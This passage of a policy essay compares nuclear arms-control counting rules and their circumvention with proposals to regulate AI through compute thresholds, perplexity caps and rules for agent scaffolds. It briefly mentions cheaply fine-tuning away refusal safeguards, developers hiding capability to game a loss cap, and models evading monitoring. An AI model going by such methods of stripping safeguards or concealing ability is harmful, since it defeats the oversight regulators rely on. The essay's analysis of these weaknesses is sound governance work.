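START's total is close to the actual number here only because its errors partly cancel out. The table also shows why comparing the treaties' limits directly is misleading. The White House announced in 2010 that New START's limit was 74 percent lower than START's. The arithmetic is correct, but many of START's 6,000 warheads were notional.

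START mainly rewarded a side for destroying launchers, because it gave only limited credit for removing warheads from missiles. The attribution rule also discouraged some tests, since a single flight with an extra warhead would raise the count for every missile of a new type. New START rewarded a side for removing warheads even if it kept the missiles. If the United States cut a hundred Minuteman IIIs from three warheads each to one, its total fell by 200, but it could store those warheads outside any limit and put them back later. Kristensen expected this to favour the United States, whose missiles had plenty of empty spaces, while Russia's were nearly full. Both treaties counted bombers as carrying fewer warheads than they could hold. The Moscow Treaty let each side define which warheads counted, which favoured the side with the narrower definition.

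SALT had required no access to the other side's missiles, but counting warheads more accurately did. START's attributed numbers depended on flight tests, so each side needed to read the data the other's missiles transmitted in flight. START's official *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* describes a ban on encrypting those data, with limited exceptions, and permanent monitors at factories for mobile missiles. New START required data from at most five tests a year, but each side had to show inspectors the outlines of the warheads on a missile the inspectors chose. The bomber rule was least accurate where Russia refused access.

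Regulators of AI agents could likewise ask firms to declare what each deployment can do, instead of relying on test results for the whole product. The declarations would be more accurate than the test results only if someone could check a sample of them.

### After the expiry of New START

The two countries extended New START in February 2021 for the five years it allowed. Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty in February 2023. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone over the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Working declarations and inspections would have given the United States better evidence of whether it did.

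In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended, but without verification. President Trump told a reporter that the idea sounded good, but the United States never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits American or Russian nuclear forces. That September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks on a replacement should already have begun because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

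On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

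Trump wants China in any new agreement. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, about double the 2019 estimate, and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. The American and Russian figures include weapons in storage and shorter-range weapons, which New START never limited. If the three countries adopted the treaty's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could more than double its arsenal again without reaching it.

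## How states got round the counting rules

Washington and Moscow accused each other of cheating on arms treaties for decades, but the accusations covered several kinds of conduct. Some alleged a breach, meaning conduct the text forbids, such as deploying a missile that a treaty bans. Others concerned lawful avoidance, where a state keeps to the text but defeats what the other side thought it had secured. Still others involved a disputed reading, where the two governments disagree about what the text covers. No court can settle such a disagreement, so it can outlast the treaty.

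The distinction matters because better inspections help against a breach, but in most cases of lawful avoidance the other side already knew what was happening and could only try to negotiate better wording next time.

### Breaches

Some breaches were minor, and the two sides dealt with them quietly. SALT I required the Soviet Union to dismantle old launchers as new submarine tubes replaced them, and by 1976 it was late in dismantling 41 of them. It admitted the delay before the Americans complained, and promised to finish by June and to start no more sea trials of missile submarines until it had finished. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) quotes a State Department report that the Soviet Union kept both promises. Its authors are otherwise very suspicious of Soviet conduct, which makes the finding more credible.

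A much more serious case ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and their launchers. From 2014 to 2018 the State Department reported annually that Russia was violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, which the United States later identified as the 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), American officials also said that Russia had deployed several battalions equipped with the missile.

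The treaty let both sides test sea-launched and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land, since those missiles were legal. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and later less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either series of tests could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range.

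Russia denies the charge and puts the missile's range at 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign military attachés a launcher and the missile's container, but nobody can work out a missile's range from its container. The United States hasn't published its flight data either, so outsiders can't check the American account directly. *The Moratorium That Was None*, an independent technical analysis, concludes that the missile's range significantly exceeds the 500-kilometre limit.

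If the American account is right, splitting up the tests made Russia's breach harder to prove but did not make it legal. The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before it ran out of fuel, so a short test flight did not make a long-range missile permissible. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on intelligence and diplomacy, and American officials raised the missile with Russia more than 30 times. The type rule also made it harder for Russia to back down, because it would have had to give up every missile of the type and every launcher of a type that had fired one. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019) describes the missile as the reason.

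Large breaches of the numerical limits seem to have been rare. Russia suspended New START in 2023, but the State Department found "with high confidence" that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*.

### Lawful avoidance

SALT I froze launchers but let both sides modernise the missiles inside them, so its limits did not cover MIRVs. American negotiators did try to restrict missile size. Under the agreement, neither side could convert a silo for a "light" missile into one for a "heavy" missile, and the Soviet Union could keep about 313 heavy ones.

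The agreement never defined "heavy". The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I* shows that the Americans knew this was a problem. On the day of signing, their delegation said it regretted that the Soviets would not accept a definition, and that the United States would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service.

That missile was the Soviet SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres. By early 1975 the Soviet Union was replacing SS-11s with SS-19s, which were about 100 cubic metres. The SS-19 was heavy by the American definition, but the Soviet Union had never agreed to it, and the State Department told the Senate in 1978 that the missile was not a violation. A one-sided statement binds only the side that makes it. The Soviet Union had made one too, claiming a right to extra submarines if America's NATO allies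 built more, and the United States rejected it.

The agreed limit of 10 to 15 percent on enlarging silos didn't keep the SS-19 out either, because the two sides never said whether it applied to depth, diameter or both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume grows with the square of its diameter:

- 15 percent deeper gives 15 percent more volume.
- 15 percent wider gives 32 percent more (1.15² = 1.32).
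- 15 percent deeper and wider gives 52 percent more (1.15³ = 1.52).

Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, insisted that only one dimension could grow by the full amount. American intelligence did not detect any silos beyond the limit, so the Soviet engineers apparently fitted a missile 45 percent larger into the space they were allowed. The defence analyst Colin Gray pointed out another option, which the SS-19 did not use. If compressed gas pushes a missile out before its engine lights, the silo needs less empty space around the missile, and the silo's usable diameter can grow by up to half.

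SALT II closed both gaps with numerical limits. It allowed a silo's volume to grow by no more than 32 percent, however the owner achieved it, and defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or payload than the heaviest light missile either side had deployed by June 1979. In practice, that light missile was the SS-19. The new definition therefore stopped anything larger but confirmed that the SS-19, which had caused the trouble, counted as light. Soviet records in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* show 60 SS-19s in 1975 and 360 in 1984. At six warheads each, the 360 missiles carried 2,160.

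The RS-26, a Russian missile from the 2010s, shows how a country can choose a test that puts a weapon in the category it prefers. The INF Treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in a test. A missile that had once flown more than 5,500 kilometres therefore counted as intercontinental, which made it subject to New START's limits but not to the INF ban. According to the National Strategic Research Institute's *Russia's November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro*, after a failed test in 2011, Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,700 kilometres to Kamchatka, presumably to qualify it as intercontinental. It then flew the missile four times over about 2,000 kilometres.

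A ballistic missile flies further with a lighter payload, so one long flight reveals little about how its owner means to use it. CSIS's *RS-26 Rubezh* reports that the shorter tests used heavier payloads and suggests that these tests could have put Russia in violation. The arms researcher Pavel Podvig, quoted in The War Zone's *The Story of Russia's Secretive RS-26 Intermediate-Range Ballistic Missile*, calls the RS-26 "in effect" an intermediate-range missile.

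But short flights are weak evidence of a violation. The National Strategic Research Institute thinks Russia used the inland range to make foreign intelligence collection harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington* notes that the US Navy once flew a Trident II only 2,200 kilometres, though the missile can fly more than 7,400, and nobody called it an INF missile. Under the treaty's wording, the RS-26 looks like lawful avoidance at worst. A better rule would have required the qualifying flight to carry a normal payload.

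SALT covered land-based missiles only if their range exceeded 5,500 kilometres, which left out the Soviet SS-20. American analysts who decoded the missile's test signals came to believe that it had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. Replacing the ballast with fuel could give it intercontinental range. SALT II addressed this partly by restricting the encryption of test data.

The United States avoided the Moscow Treaty's limit of 2,200 deployed warheads by moving weapons. Its own definition of a deployed warhead left out bombs in central storage. Kristensen reports that in the five years or so before 2010 the country moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from its bomber bases to central storage, leaving at the bases only the weapons it wanted to count against the limit.

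This was lawful, and it had a real effect because crews would need time to bring the weapons back, but the United States still had them. New START removed the incentive to move weapons by counting each bomber as one warhead, which left most of the weapons uncounted.

A state can also delay the event that makes a weapon count. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 62 modern missile submarines, and American intelligence later found 64 at sea. The Carter administration said this was not a violation because the extra boats had not begun sea trials. A similar rule applied to the RS-26 missile. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Rubezh Ballistic Missile Disappears off the Radar* cites Podvig's point that a missile remains a prototype, and does not exist for treaty purposes, until the state has launched it 20 times or begun serial production. Russia postponed showing the missile to American inspectors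 from 2015 to 2016, and still had not done so when the article was written.

A state can avoid a count most completely by building a weapon that none of the treaty's categories describe. New START limited intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, their launchers, and heavy bombers. Russia has since developed Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials argued that some of the country's new weapons fell outside the treaty's definitions. American officials effectively agreed in 2019 when they complained to the Senate that these weapons would not count. Two other new Russian weapons did count, the heavy Sarmat missile and the Avangard, a glide vehicle that an intercontinental missile carries. Russia showed the Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019.

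New START's drafters had expected new kinds of weapon and let either side raise them in a joint commission, but the commission could change what counted only if both sides agreed. Russia's ambassador in Washington said in 2019 that his country wasn't interested in expanding the treaty, and that talks on a new one would have to cover American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons as well. The two countries extended New START in 2021 without changing its definitions.

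The United States had used definitions in a similar but more innocent way thirty years earlier. START banned ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, and the American Pegasus rocket, which launches satellites, drops from an aircraft. According to the official analysis of START's definitions, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States told Soviet negotiators in January 1991 that Pegasus was neither a ballistic missile nor a weapon-delivery vehicle, and they accepted this. The same passage excludes from the ban weapons that glide for part of their flight.

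### Disputed readings

The longest dispute was over whether the Soviet Tu-22M, which Americans called the Backfire, counted as a heavy bomber. If it did, the Soviet Union would have to scrap other missiles or bombers to stay within SALT II's limits. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) traces the argument.

SALT II defined intercontinental missiles by their range but set no range for heavy bombers. It listed four existing types as heavy and added any future type that could carry out "the mission of a heavy bomber" as well as those could. The Soviet Backfire, which Pentagon staff called "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber", was hard to classify. American agencies agreed that it could probably just reach the United States without refuelling, on a one-way flight at high altitude. They disagreed about its exact range and about whether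 the Soviet Union would ever use it that way, given how well it suited attacks on Europe and on ships at sea.

A clear definition would have been awkward for both sides. The United States didn't want to discuss refuelling, because its bombers depended on a large tanker fleet that it was keeping out of the talks. The Soviet Union had argued in SALT I that a weapon was strategic if it could strike the other side's homeland. The Backfire arguably met that test, but so did American aircraft based in Europe, which the United States was determined not to count. By May 1975 the argument within the American delegation was so bitter that its head ordered his staff to stop trying to define "heavy bomber".

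The two sides settled the dispute with a promise outside the treaty. In June 1979 Leonid Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire bomber intercontinental range, by refuelling or otherwise, and would not increase its production rate. When Carter pressed him, Brezhnev confirmed that the rate was 30 a year. Carter said at the summit that any significant upgrade to the bomber's range or payload would be inconsistent with the promise, and the Soviets replied that American interpretations did not bind them.

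START again left out the Backfire in 1991, this time in exchange for a Soviet promise to keep no more than 300 in the air force and 200 in the navy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* explains that the promise was political, so breaking it would have had diplomatic consequences but no legal ones.

The United States got similar treatment for its sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles. The Soviet Union wanted START to cover them, but the United States replied that the missiles weren't strategic and that nobody could verify a limit on them. Both governments instead promised to deploy no more than 880. The Backfire promise contained a limit that might have mattered, but this one was higher than any inventory the United States had or planned.

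Launchers caused a different kind of dispute under the INF Treaty. Russia answered the charge about the 9M729 with a charge against American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. These sites use a land-based version of the Mk 41, a launcher that on American warships can fire both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The treaty banned launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles even when empty, so Russia argued that the sites were illegal. The United States replied that the launchers on land lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk and had never fired one.

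Both readings survived because the treaty had no agreed way to tell a launcher that could fire a banned missile from one that merely resembled it. The Deep Cuts Commission's *INF Treaty Compliance* noted that outside experts had suggested reciprocal visits to the disputed sites and missiles, but that neither government had changed its official position. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from an Mk 41 on the ground in California. The Pentagon said the system differed from the one in Romania. The test still showed that Russia's worry was technically reasonable, but not that the sites in Europe had broken the treaty.

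Russia had a similar complaint about New START, which let a side take a launcher or bomber out of the count by converting it so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The United States disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all, and converted 41 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russia said it could not confirm that the tubes and aircraft were incapable of nuclear use. It also objected that the United States had left four training silos out of the count. Russia counted 901 American launchers and bombers in February 2018, against the 800 that the United States declared and the treaty allowed.

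American officials replied that their procedures complied with the treaty. The main question was how hard a conversion had to be to undo. A shipyard that disables a missile tube can presumably restore it, and a strict enough reading of "incapable" would rule out nearly every conversion short of destruction. SALT II had partly addressed this problem for bombers by requiring visible differences that showed what a converted aircraft could no longer do. Such a rule works less well for changes to internal equipment, because inspectors have to look inside and agree on what they have seen. Russia's ambassador said in 2019 that his government would not discuss extending New START until the United States dealt with the complaint, but Russia agreed to the extension in 2021 with the complaint still unsettled.

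### Patterns to look for in other rules

Each of these methods uses a feature that a counting rule for a technology other than nuclear weapons could easily have. The last column of the table therefore gives a question to ask about a new rule before it takes effect.

| Pattern | Feature that makes it possible | Question for a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Improve an item inside its category | The rule limits the number of items but not some quality that matters | How much more dangerous could an item become without changing the count? |
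| Argue an item out of its category | A list or an intended purpose defines the category | Can both sides measure whether an item belongs? |
| Choose the test that fixes the category | One result decides the classification | Who picks the test, and does it have to resemble normal use? |
| Assemble a banned item from permitted steps | Exemptions apply to each step separately | Does anyone examine the steps together? |
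| Move an item across a boundary | The item's location decides whether it counts | How quickly could the owner move it back? |
| Convert an item reversibly | A converted item leaves the count | How long would it take to undo the conversion, and would anyone notice? |
| Stop short of the counting event | An item counts only after a set event | What can the owner do with it before then? |
| Build outside the definitions | The definitions describe existing technology | Who can add a new kind of item, and can the owner veto it? |

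The negotiators also tried a general remedy, a promise in SALT II not to circumvent the treaty "in any other manner". The wording seems broad enough to cover everything in the table, but the clause had no test for circumvention and no independent judge, so an accused government could deny that its conduct qualified. They put most of their effort into precise definitions instead, and by 1991 START needed a separate annex for them, the State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex*.

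Precise definitions worked best for properties both sides could measure, such as the volume of a silo. They also took a long time to negotiate, because the country that benefited from a gap had to agree to close it. By the time SALT II was signed, seven years after SALT I, the Soviet Union already had about 200 SS-19s in its silos.

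## Attaching rules to the model and its weights

Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the property of an AI model that regulators can measure most easily. California's legislature, the EU and the US Commerce Department have written rules for models above a compute threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit based instead on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer published a list of objections twelve days later.

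### Why regulators look to the model first

The case for regulating models has three premises: few companies can train the best ones, nobody can run an agent without a model's weights, and a safeguard in the weights protects everything built on them.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American firms are at the frontier of AI and that their systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. A small regulator can keep track of ten companies far more easily than of every business that runs an agent.

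But catching up takes much less compute than going first. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its large R1 model. It reported that one of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they contained 4 billion tokens in total, and one pass through them took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations (6 × 32 billion × 4 billion). That is less than a ten-thousandth of 10²⁵, the threshold in EU law. The estimate excludes the compute used to train R1.

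The developer also controls the weights only while it keeps them private. If OpenAI finds that a customer is using a hosted model for fraud, it can cut off the customer, add a filter or retrain the model. A developer that publishes its weights can't do any of this to copies people have already downloaded. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them for anyone to download. Deleting one copy doesn't show that the others are gone, so a rule about open weights has to take effect before release.

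Safeguards in the model save a lot of duplicated effort. If a developer trains its model to ignore instructions hidden in a supplier's PDF, every company that pays invoices with that model benefits. The EU relies on model safeguards to address malicious uses of agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the EU AI Act contains little on such misuse, while the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes extensive precautions for developers.

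Anyone who holds the weights can usually remove a safeguard through further training, at a small fraction of the original cost. Even an intact safeguard can't prepare a model for every setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that ran an office vending machine and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Anthropic improved the model and the oversight, which included a second agent as "CEO", and the agent did much better at the company's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

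Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that rules built around a discrete model or system will probably miss the risks of deploying agents in the real world. This is convincing for agents that run vending machines or handle invoices, but less so for a model that can help someone design a pathogen. That ability is dangerous in almost any software built around the model, and the model's developer is in the best position to test for it.

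### How the thresholds work

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so.

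A chip that did 400 trillion useful operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a developer would run something like 100,000 chips for a month. At $2 an hour for each chip, this would cost about $139 million.

Critics complained that computing would get cheaper and the bill would eventually cover ordinary models, so its sponsors added the $100 million condition. This solved that problem but made coverage depend on the price of computing. If the price of a chip-hour fell to $1.40, the same training run would cost $97 million and the bill would no longer cover it, although the resulting model would be just as dangerous.

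Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had shown that models become a catastrophic risk at 10²⁶ operations. Most of the bill's supporters defended the figure as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered. California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, still kept 10²⁶ in its definition of a frontier model.

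The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can designate a model below it. SB 1047 allowed neither, so a poorly chosen threshold would have mattered more.

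Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that doesn't know that figure can use a third of the relevant compute threshold instead. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

This rule leaves most small businesses alone. If the invoice-paying company trains an adapter for a model with 100 billion parameters on ten million tokens of old invoices, the same rule of thumb puts the training at about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a millionth of the 10²⁵ that would make the company a provider. But someone who trains the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests may use no more computation than that, and so would also fall below the threshold. SALT I's limit on enlarging missile silos had a similar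 weakness and failed to keep out the SS-19.

The United States tried to control where weights could go. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or in a group of close allies. The rule did not cover open weights, which anyone could already download. It also did not cover closed models less capable than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

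Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, so the episode doesn't show how well such a control would have worked. A licence requirement doesn't stop theft, and a file of weights fits on a portable drive, so the rule would have depended heavily on how well developers secured their servers.

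### Whether training compute still tracks ability

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far less, according to Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article from 机器之心, reports his disclosure, made in December 2026. Some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI could do. By that count, SB 1047 would have missed most of the models a leading developer released two years after the veto. They may still have exceeded the EU's lower threshold, since a model trained with far less than 10²⁶ operations could easily have taken more than 10²⁵.

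The trouble was already visible in the month of the veto, when OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The company released a much smaller version, o1-mini, alongside it. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. (Whether o1 itself would have crossed the line is in dispute.)

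Training compute also doesn't measure how much computing a model uses to answer a question. The o1 models do better on many tasks when they have more time, which takes more computing per question but doesn't change the weights. If a developer tests a model's hacking ability with one minute per problem, a customer who gives it an hour may find the same weights considerably more capable. SALT I had the same kind of gap. It limited missile launchers but not warheads, so each side could use MIRVs to put more warheads on each missile.

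Small models improved so much mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code and gets rewards for success. When legislators first considered compute thresholds, experts thought about 99 percent of training compute went into pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025 observers estimated that the later stages used 10 to 20 percent and expected that share to grow. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability with relatively little compute, so two models trained with the same total compute may differ widely in ability.

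Developers and regulators must also agree on which operations count as training. Here is an invented example:

| Use of compute | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating artificial training data with another model | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Repeating work after a crash | 0.5 × 10²⁵ |

The first two rows total 9 × 10²⁵, which is below SB 1047's threshold, and all four total 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above it. Under a recital in the EU AI Act, generating artificial training data and fine-tuning both count toward the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two harder questions. They ask what should happen if a model keeps learning after deployment, since its training would never end, and what should happen if a developer uses a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold.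 American states could easily give different answers, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept their models below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan thought models missed by compute thresholds would be a temporary problem, because the most powerful models of the next few years would probably exceed any threshold set in 2025. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that efficiency improved too fast for this to happen, at least at Anthropic. Lowering the threshold would cover the missed models, but it would also cover many older, weaker ones that used their compute less efficiently.

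But unlike other measures, compute can alert a regulator to a large model before the model exists, because developers have to plan their computing in advance. Nobody can test a model's abilities that early, so a compute threshold may be more useful as an early warning than as a way to judge which models are dangerous.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to measure what pretraining achieves instead of how much arithmetic it uses. He argues that most of what AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

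Suppose an invoice contains the words "due within thirty days". Before each word, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the four words that actually appear had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each probability and drop the minus sign, which gives 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 0.69.
2. Average them to get 1.04. This is the log-perplexity, also known as the loss.
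3. Raise *e* to that power to get the perplexity, about 2.8. On average the model was as unsure as if it had to choose among 2.8 equally likely words.

If a better model gives "within" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the loss falls to 0.87 and the perplexity to 2.4.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on a collection of its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's essay, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 across these models. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

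Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not exceed a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to the current tools that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki's essay doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

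Perplexity is attractive mainly because it reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. If Anthropic finds a way to train an equally good model with 90 percent less compute, the model's perplexity stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Perplexity would also still work if AI systems took over most of the research, because it measures the result of the research rather than the effort put into it.

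Comparing models from different companies is harder, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. On OpenAI's scale, that gap is roughly the distance from GPT-3.5 to the model that produced the mathematics results. Davidmanheim (2026) argues in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a naive comparison would be unfair to Anthropic, which uses more tokens per word. OpenAI employees replied that this would not be hard to correct, and they are right, since a regulator could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

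### Anthropic's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The figures in the table come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

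| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. As thezvi observes, OpenAI's curve hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more.

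Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. If so, regulators could require extra tests for every model below a certain loss and rarely burden a weak one, but they would sometimes be badly wrong if they treated every model above that loss as safe.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides an independent estimate of how much progress a cap on loss would miss. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, predicting each model's capability score from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap would at most halve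 the speed of progress.

Ivanov isn't sure that it carries over. The 19 models come from a period when developers could improve both stages of training. Under a cap, developers would presumably move money and staff into reinforcement learning, and abilities at a fixed loss might rise faster than before.

Kaplan also worries about that shift because reinforcement learning may be more likely to teach a model behaviour that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A cap that pushes developers towards this kind of training could therefore make models less safe at a given level of ability, though it is unclear by how much.

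Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. It could still be extremely capable. The Soviet Union may similarly have flown its SS-20 missile with ballast to make it look less capable than it was.

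An auditor would notice the missing Z. Subtler changes are harder to judge. For example, training a model to predict several tokens at once could raise its loss, but a developer might have good reasons to do it. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. This would require much deeper access than checking a compute total, just as counting warheads required more intrusive inspections than counting silos.

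Even if developers complied honestly with a cap, they could keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, those methods could produce a sudden jump in capability, and a rival might steal them in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on such methods. They still favour a perplexity cap if an outside body administers it, because a delay is useful and the companies could improve the standard later, but they think there are better ways to slow AI development.

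The two companies' proposals are more alike than the exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 are evidence against a limit on loss alone, which OpenAI hadn't proposed. Kaplan would also track loss, along with how capable the model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the numbers, including those for models that the public can't use. Neither company has said at what value of any measure a developer should stop.

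Kaplan's capability score would at least have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But unlike training compute or loss, the score is not a property of the weights alone. A tester has to choose how long the model may think, what instructions it receives and which tools it can use, and each choice can change the score. A limit on a finished model's capability therefore depends partly on the scaffold around it.

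## Attaching rules to the scaffold

Most controlled tests from 2026 find that an agent's results depend more on its model than on its scaffold. But the scaffold also contains the approval steps, the logs and the links between agents, which a regulator may care about more than test scores. Scaffolds are difficult to attach rules to, though, because they are ordinary software that takes little work to write and is hard to define.

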